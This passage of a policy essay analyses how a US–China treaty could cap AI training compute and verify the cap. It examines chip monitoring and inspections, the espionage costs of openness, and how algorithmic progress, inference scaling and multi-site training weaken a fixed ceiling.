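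*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several largely independent kinds of evidence. Security features in the chips could log the chips' activity, while network taps and power sensors would provide separate checks on the log. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work would help with both declared and undeclared sites. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement. It also limits its analysis to violations that use thousands of chips for several months, which at H100 speeds means runs of roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP or more, a threshold above MIRI's proposed ceiling.

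### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues think a state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. Ansari (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* after rating 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips.

| Method | What a rival would learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site | Usable now |
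| Power monitoring | Roughly how busy a site is | Usable now |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run produced a given model | Needs research and development |
| Chips that train only with every party's approval | That all parties allowed the run | Speculative |

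The treaty would limit operations, and the one method in the table that counts them directly isn't ready. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an operator who wants to falsify the counts. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement from published work, so secret government research could be further along.

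*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments could act now by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and computing logs, question employees and visit the data centres. This needs no new technology and would probably make it very hard to run a large forbidden project inside an inspected company.

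It would help much less with a project elsewhere. The commentary relies on chipmakers' production and sales records for that, with satellite images and electricity data as checks. But production records only show how many chips exist, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates suggest that sales records can be wrong about where hundreds of thousands of them went.

### What openness costs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. Each state wants enough access to confirm that its rival is complying, but that access will usually reveal other things too, which can include weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war.

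AI data centres are a difficult case because the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military. An inspector checking a training total could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A rival, especially one with good AI tools, might also work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a long series of harmless-looking reports.

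Daley worries that this could become a cycle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival's capital then demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. He suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm what data left the building, but he doubts that anyone can stop all leakage.

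Technical experts can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

AI Frontiers' commentary answers that AI companies already leak so much that inspectors would learn little that spies couldn't get anyway. This is probably partly true, since employees move between companies and the methods are hard to keep secret. But the argument is weaker for military and intelligence work on the same chips than for companies' trade secrets. A government that suspects its rival of stealing secrets may also be unwilling to make the theft easier.

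A lower ceiling makes inspections more intrusive. If inspectors need 2,900 samples instead of 28, or have to account for almost every hour of chip time, they will see much more of what the other country is doing.

### Ceilings that are both visible and restrictive

Without inspectors, a rival could police a ceiling only if breaking it required a site large enough for satellites to detect. If a cheating state would spend at most a year on one run, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Satellites might miss a site of that size, so the state might break any lower ceiling without being seen.

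A ceiling can also be so high that it restricts nobody, because no developer wants to carry out a larger run. Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the public record, then, only a ceiling between about 1.3 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP would both restrict developers and let a rival see a violation. The familiar 10^26 ceiling falls just below this range, though a state breaking it from a 10,000-chip site would have to keep the site hidden for more than nine months.

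Both ends of the range are uncertain. If undisclosed runs have already passed 10^27, a ceiling of 10^27 would also restrict someone. But training in 8-bit arithmetic would raise the lower end to about 2.5 × 10^26, and if a state could hide 100,000 H100s, the lower end would rise to 1.3 × 10^27, more than twice Grok 4's total. Relying on outside observation alone would be a considerable risk for both governments.

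Chip tracking and inspections could make lower ceilings possible by shrinking the largest site a state could hide. If that site were limited to 1,000 H100s, the lower end of the range would fall to about 1.3 × 10^25. For a ceiling of 10^24, tracking and inspections would have to find groups of about 80 H100s. MIRI's treaty would in principle cover groups that small, since it leaves only clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. But even the AI Futures Project expects to miss 1.5% of chips, which is enough for more than 3,700 groups of 80.

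## How better algorithms change what a fixed limit allows

As model designs, training methods and data improve, the same number of operations yields a stronger model. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow stronger models from year to year, even if inspectors could find every group of 80 chips.

### One trend, two effects

Effective compute puts this change into a formula. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date:

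E = C × g^t

Here C is the number of operations in the run, t is years since the reference date, and g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If g is 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years after the treaty starts has an effective compute of 9 × 10^26. It should produce about as good a model as a run nine times larger would have produced when the treaty started.

If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the compute a developer needs to match an old model after t years is the original amount divided by g^t. At g = 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later.

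Effective compute rises as algorithms improve, so the best model allowed under the ceiling keeps getting better and the ceiling holds developers back less than the governments expected. The compute required for a given capability also falls, so people with far fewer chips can match earlier leading models. After a tenfold fall, 1,000 H100s can achieve with a smaller run what used to take 10,000, and a site with only 1,000 chips is much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as more groups become able to cause a violation, but under a fixed ceiling the smaller run isn't a violation. To keep the capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the ceiling towards run sizes at which the search for hidden chips fails.

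The formula simplifies by using the same g for both effects. A developer catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs and already knows that the target is reachable, while a developer at the frontier has neither advantage. But old capabilities take less compute for everyone only if the methods spread, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its best methods secret.

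### How researchers estimate the gain

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much models improved over some period, subtract the improvement that extra compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity.

The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a curve to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, though their total gain for the period, 22,000-fold, averages slightly less, about 2.5-fold a year. Later models tend to be larger, so a fit like this can count an effect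 of size as an effect of time. One critic, Whitfill, thinks correcting for this could cut the total by about a factor of ten.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead. For each score, the author takes the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. If one model reaches a score with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another reaches it six months later with 2 × 10^24, the compute required has fallen fourfold in half a year, or 16-fold a year. For models from 2023 to 2025, the author estimates that it fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

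The 60× estimate rests on far fewer models than Ho's, and a single wasteful model at the start of a trend line can make the line very steep. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author accepts that the outliers linked to Grok 3 amount to roughly one data point, but replies that the compute needed also falls steeply at scores those outliers don't affect. The estimate leaves out closed models without good compute figures, and the author expects that including them would, if anything, raise the rate. It includes gains from post-training, which Ho's 2024 figure mostly doesn't.

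There are other ways to get at g:

- Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated to larger ones. They could account for a gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.
- Cunningham and colleagues give a simpler yardstick. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026 thanks to better algorithms, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.
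- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year when both the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the entire training stack: 3.5-fold a year from a 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues, and tenfold from Ho's 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the figure was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

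The required compute falls tenfold after time t, where g^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln g.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Fixed data and model size | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from experiments | 3.1 years |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5× | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 years |
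| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | Entire training stack | 1.8 years |
| Amodei | 4× | A guess | 1.7 years |
| Ho, 2026 | 10× | Entire training stack | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catching up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 10 to 7 months |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the estimates cover different years and different parts of training. The recent estimates are also less reliable, because the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing their training compute. Epoch AI's estimates for closed models were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the compute figures for two models released a year apart were both wrong by that much, in opposite directions, a true threefold efficiency gain could look like either a 0.6-fold or a 14.5-fold gain. Inferring compute from benchmark scores and then using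 it to calculate efficiency is also partly circular.

### What a drifting limit still does

Whether a fixed limit becomes useless within a few years depends on what the two governments want it for.

Suppose the two governments want to rule out a dangerous capability that, with the methods available at signing, would take 100 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, they alone would close the gap in ln 100 / ln g years, which is 4.2 years if g is 3 and two years if g is 10. The treaty would then have failed at its purpose even if both countries had complied with it. Neither government would know the date in advance, because nobody knows how large the gap is at signing.

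If they want to buy time instead, the ceiling has to be judged against what would have happened without it. Training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year on top of the algorithmic gains. With a ceiling at the size of the largest run on the day of signing, the wait for that same hundredfold increase in effective compute looks like this:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait without a ceiling | Wait with a ceiling | How many times longer |
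|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.2 years | 9.8 years | 4.4 |
| 3× | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 |
| 60× | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 |

The last column is 1 + ln 5 / ln g, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. At threefold a year, a ceiling would more than double the wait. But Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence for as long as safety research takes, potentially decades, and a fixed ceiling alone would fall far short of that at every rate in the table.

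The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can be used to estimate roughly how much the best lawful model would improve. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If algorithmic gains work just like extra compute, a threefold gain each year would add about seven points a year under a fixed ceiling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an improvement the company made in at most 19 months. At the slower rate under a ceiling, the same improvement would take about 27 months.

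Two rivals may also value the limit as a guarantee that neither can pull ahead through scale alone. Better algorithms weaken that guarantee much less. If both sides have the same methods, one that trains with ten times the permitted compute gets ten times the effective compute of a rival that stays at the limit, whatever the year, so each side still benefits from the other's restraint.

### Whether a ceiling would slow the algorithms too

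All these sums treat g as a constant that a treaty wouldn't affect. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt it.

One study compared Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that Transformers replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study estimates that even early Transformers would have needed 352 times less compute than LSTMs. Most of the other innovations tested gave less than a twofold gain, and the gain was about the same at every size. In the study's reconstruction, the move to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88% of all progress from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

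A single invention can look like years of steady progress, because its advantage grows as companies make larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with Transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind shows an efficiency gain of about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly gain, when compared with ordinary Transformers. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, this kind of progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

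I would be a mistake to lean on this too hard, though.

The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the study covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The lowest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, is also about 77 times larger than the largest run to which the study extrapolates. Developers under such a ceiling would keep every advantage that scale has already given them, and they could still benefit from a new design that helps only in runs above 10^22 FLOP. They would lose only the gains that require runs larger than the ceiling.

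The training time needed to match GPT-2's performance fell 700-fold, even though GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the target stayed the same. Some of the methods responsible may have come from much larger training runs, but evidently a lot of progress is possible without trying to match larger models.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing, so a compute ceiling would eventually stop progress completely. They offer the formula as an illustration, not an estimate, and nobody knows how close current AI is to this extreme case.

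Algorithm research also needs compute. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other work. But a ceiling on the size of each run doesn't limit the number of runs. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a company with 100,000 H100s could still carry out about 125 experiments of 10^25 FLOP in a year. It might have more chips available for experiments than before, because it could no longer use them for a run above the ceiling. The need for research compute is therefore a better argument for limiting chips than for limiting the size of training runs.

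Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms have favoured large runs partly because companies kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting limit, they suggest, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is conjecture, but it is plausible, because companies that could lawfully beat a competitor only by getting more out of 10^26 operations would put their money and best researchers into doing so.

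How fast algorithmic efficiency improves depends on how fast research effort grows. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, both have been tripling each year. If that relationship holds, research effort would have to keep tripling for efficiency to do the same. If a treaty deterred investors and effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 1.5-fold a year as well.

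AI systems could supply some of the extra effort. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, with AI speeding up its own improvement even if human labour and training compute stay fixed, which is close to the situation under a ceiling. In their model, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. Even so, spread over the 16 points between Claude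 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is 9% a point, below the threshold. The research group METR found a similar limit in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but more or less stalled after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

For now, AI probably isn't improving itself fast enough to make a ceiling pointless. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, and they don't rule out crossing the 15% mark soon. If that happened under a treaty, g would rise every year, and the waiting times in the tables above would all be too long.

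### How long the number keeps its first meaning

Heim and Koessler regard a developer's discovery of a better method as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. They conclude that regulators should review thresholds at least every couple of months, but they don't assume that thresholds should always go down. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, but they also bring stronger models within reach of small companies and universities, and regulators may want to raise the threshold to exempt them. The rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper bound on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may get better at coping with a given capability.

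This works well for a regulator, but two rivals would both have to agree to every change, and progress would be harder to distinguish from evasion. A government that spends heavily on training more capable models with 10^26 operations would be complying fully while defeating the limit's purpose.

The United States and China could instead write the limit in effective compute, so that it tightened automatically as algorithms improved. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use, a developer can know the result only after training, and a company could make its model do badly on the chosen test. Outsiders may also need proprietary information to check the figure. In that case, the two countries would have to show each other the methods that make their models better.

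Scher and colleagues would rather slow algorithmic progress by banning some research on algorithms, and checking compliance through measures such as interviews and whistleblowers. MIRI adds that inspectors could keep a whitelist that restricts monitored training runs to algorithms from before the treaty. These measures would keep what the limit allows more stable than any other proposal would, but inspectors would have to understand the training code as well as count the chips. A few researchers with a new idea also leave much less evidence than a data centre does. MIRI warns that the ban would become harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread.

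Without a research ban, most estimates of progress in pretraining fall between twofold and fourfold a year, so the effective compute of a run at the limit grows tenfold in about two to three years. Ho's 2026 estimate would make that one year, and Gundlach's lowest would make it five. For matching an existing model with less compute, MIRI's estimate of seven to ten months may be right for the recent past, but that pace might not last under a ceiling, because there would be fewer new and larger models to learn from. Nobody has measured any of these rates under a ceiling.

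A threefold gain a year is probably still the most reasonable planning figure, though it is more likely to be too low than too high if post-training is included. At that rate, two governments that set the limit at 10^26 because they thought 10^27 was too dangerous would be allowing the equivalent of 10^27 after 25 months.

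## Capability gained after training and through inference

A developer can also get a stronger system without changing the training run, by using more compute afterwards. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays under a 10^26 FLOP ceiling however much compute its owner later uses to run it.

### Getting more from the same model

The simplest way to gain capability through inference is to let the model write more intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a chain of reasoning a hundred times longer takes at least a hundred times as much compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes the usual result, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. If going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds ten points, adding another ten requires going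 to 100,000.

Another method is to run the model many times on one problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that results are usually worse across a set of problems with the same average success rate, because some problems are harder than others. A model that succeeds 2% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest also averages 1%, but it can't solve more than half of them however many attempts it makes. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the 500 attempts, which is easy for a program with automatic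 tests and hard for a business plan.

Developers can also surround the model with software that lets it act as an agent, running commands, reading the results, keeping notes and trying again. Several copies can divide up a job or check each other's work. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that the capability lies in this software as much as in the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how much agents improve with larger token budgets. On about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, and the newest models were still improving above 100 million.

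Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters and makes long chains of reasoning much more productive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford tried to separate the gains due to this training from those due to longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier Anthropic model that he assumed was the same model before its reasoning training. He credited the training with whatever improvement remained when both models used the same number of tokens, and longer reasoning with the rest.

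| Test | Gain from the training itself | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Even a treaty that counted all the compute used for reinforcement learning would therefore have missed most of the compute behind these gains. But the data cover only one pair of models from one company, and two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data to attribute about half the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. Ord attributes more of it to longer reasoning because he also counts the extra text the model writes when its separate reasoning mode is off.

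### The exchange rate between training and inference

Researchers often ask how much extra inference compute would make up for a cut in training compute. Later writers mostly start from the estimates in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which were made before companies had released any reasoning models.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute |
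|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to a million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last of these rates only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs. Each method also stops helping at some point, and they expected that combining methods would usually reduce the training compute needed by no more than a factor of 100 to 1,000.

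Ord condensed such results into a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. The research he cites gives a range of 0.5 to 1. The table applies these rates to a model that must match one trained with 10^26 FLOP and run normally.

| Inference compute multiplied by | Training needed at a rate of 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
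| 100 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

The lower rows probably stretch the rule too far for most tasks, but a hundredfold increase is ordinary for a reasoning model.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published test results for models with different amounts of training in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to perform equally well, which is consistent with Ord's rule.

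However, his own token counts differ by a factor of only 14, and a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. If the model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters, as the standard training recipe implies, 14 times the tokens take less than five times the operations. The trade may therefore require less inference compute than he suggests, though the training figures for closed models are estimates, and errors in them could shift the result either way.

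Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train a model. Roberts and colleagues looked for the best combination of model size, amount of data and number of attempts under fixed training and inference budgets. They found that developers should train a much smaller model on far more data than the standard recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, that recipe gives a model with about 900 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of the size trained on four times the data would use the same training compute, and it could make four times as many attempts at each problem with the same inference compute. All the models in their experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, so the best size for such a large run is an extrapolation.

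### Ord's argument

The fullest statement of the problem for compute thresholds is Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are gaining less from larger pretraining runs, so they are putting more of their compute into inference.
2. Extra inference can replace extra training, at something like the rates above.
3. Thresholds count only training compute.
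4. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^27 if its owner ran it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, and a threshold between the two would miss it.

A ceiling on the size of training runs would give companies a strong reason to spend more on inference even if pretraining still worked well. A treaty therefore doesn't depend on the claim about pretraining, which is the easiest to dispute. The owner of a model also wouldn't have to pay 10,000 times as much for every problem. Ord points out that an owner could use a huge multiple of the normal inference compute on a few important problems and the normal amount on the rest.

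He distinguishes this inference at deployment from inference during training, in which a developer has the current model work on problems at great length, keeps the best results and trains the next model to produce them directly. The developer can then repeat the cycle by having the new model think at length.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network to play the board game Go by having it predict the moves that a search program would choose. The search program used the network's own suggestions to look many moves ahead. After 40 days the system had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

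Inference can weaken a training-compute ceiling in two ways. When it is used at deployment, the training count is still accurate but no longer indicates what the system can do. When it is used during training, it may push the run over the ceiling if the treaty's counting rules include it. If they don't, a developer can put a large amount of computation into a model whose counted training compute is small. That model is also more capable in every use, without needing extra computation each time, and a rival may not know about it while the company keeps it in-house.

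Go has clear rules and an unambiguous winner, but most tasks people want AI to do lack these. In the revised *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord treats the lack of a known success with language models as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial signs that companies might be using the method, such as smaller models and rapidly falling inference costs.

In the revision, Ord also softened his claim that inference at deployment would break the strategy of governing AI through thresholds, writing instead that it would complicate the strategy. He explained that methods of using more inference often plateau, and that the most capable models would probably still be ones with a lot of training compute.

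### A stronger model with a smaller count

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer.

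Epoch AI attributes the reversal to reasoning training, which it estimates can cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. For example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. OpenAI could presumably have built an even better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and it faced competitive pressure to release a model.

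A training-compute ceiling set between the totals for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published either total, so the comparison rests on outside estimates. Those estimates cover only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Part of the improvement may have come from better algorithms or from data that a larger model generated, so GPT-5 isn't a clean test of inference scaling.

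Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as it had four months earlier for o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without a compute figure, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

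### Costs, plateaus and better base models

Ord himself raises one objection to his argument, which is that a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning at every use. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could generate about 5,000 thousand-token answers a second with Llama 3.1 405B. If each answer took 10,000 times as much compute, the same chips would produce one every two seconds, or about 43,000 a day.

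Running costs limit how widely a capability spreads much more than whether a state can have it. Computing capacity far too small for a product with hundreds of millions of users might be plenty for a government that wanted to find flaws in its rival's software.

The costs also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that reaching a given level of capability gets very roughly five to ten times cheaper each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later. Some of this decline comes from training small models to imitate larger ones, so it might slow if a ceiling prevented developers from building the larger ones. More efficient chips and software would still lower costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold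 in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a model may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job. If the cost remains the same small fraction of what a person would charge, the model itself has improved. Rising token use can therefore make progress seem more dependent on expensive inference than it is. This weakens Ord's account of recent progress, but it means running costs may not limit a new capability for long.

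Plateaus in performance are a better argument for the ceiling. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every period he examined, with scores eventually levelling off or falling as the models used more tokens. But newer models can generally use more tokens before reaching that point. He also didn't study repeated sampling with selection, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings. A plateau in scores as a single chain of reasoning gets longer is weak evidence of what a developer could gain by automatically checking a million separate attempts.

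Better-trained models also tend to make better use of inference. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every inference setting. It also gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Theoretical work on simplified models suggests a similar pattern. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that inference loses its advantage over training as tasks get harder, and *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds that repeated attempts help more after more training.

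More training compute therefore remains an advantage, and each state would still gain something from the other's restraint, just as it would when algorithms improve. Ord's objection shows that a training ceiling doesn't cap what AI systems can do, but not that training compute no longer matters. Under a ceiling of 10^26, which limits the base models the two countries can build, they could still build more capable systems from those models. In the areas where answers are easiest to check, such as software, the gain could be equivalent to increasing training compute by several powers of ten.

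### A second, lower threshold

As a possible fix, Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and applying a lower one, such as 10^24, to models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer bright lines.

Setting two ceilings, with the lower one at 10^24 FLOP for models trained to reason at length, would have odd results. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be legal, but DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 to reason at length, would not. Inspectors would have to decide which kinds of post-training bring a model under the lower ceiling. Since developers now give most leading models some reasoning training, that ceiling would in practice become the main limit.

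Scher and colleagues' separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training avoids disputes about the purpose of the training, because inspectors only need to count operations. The Decoder cites an estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, apparently for its reasoning training alone, which would be about six times the limit. Neither this limit nor a rule based on purpose covers repeated sampling or better software around the model, since these need no further training.

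Negotiators could instead lower the main ceiling to leave room for inference. Under Ord's rule, the ceiling would have to be about 4 × 10^24 to keep systems below the level of a 10^26 model when their owners use 100 times the normal inference. The two governments would have to guess how much inference will be useful in a few years, and the lower limit would be much harder to verify. Counting inference toward the limit would be harder still, because the total would depend on how people use a model after it is finished.

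No government has attached duties to an amount of inference. Ansari's September 2026 review finds no such rule in the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order or Britain's non-binding approach, though that is a small sample. The review also slightly understates the EU's attention to inference. Ord notes that the code of practice accompanying the AI Act requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess their most advanced models. This can make the assessment more realistic, but heavy inference doesn't trigger an assessment.

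Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI during inference. Companies already use the technology behind 15 of them, mostly on their own services and with customers they can cut off. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

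## Training spread across many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites may make it much harder for a rival to detect. The run still takes the same number of operations and produces roughly the same model, whereas better algorithms and heavier inference change what a given number of operations can achieve.

### Two kinds of distributed training

People use "distributed training" for two different arrangements. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large computing companies that train one model across several clusters from communities that train models over the internet. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) uses "decentralisation" even more loosely. Its example of decentralisation within one organisation is Meta's Llama 3, although fast data-centre links connected the 16,000 H100s that trained it.

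Companies consider splitting a training run between large campuses to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts is easier to find across several counties or states than in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. The average site would draw more than 800 megawatts, about eighty times the detection floor, so satellites would easily find it.

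Covering a training run spread across many sites is mostly a matter of careful treaty wording. Biden's executive order applied its hardware threshold to single-site clusters. If a training ceiling also applied site by site, a company could stay under it by splitting the operations evenly among twelve campuses. A ceiling on the total operations that go into one model doesn't have this gap.
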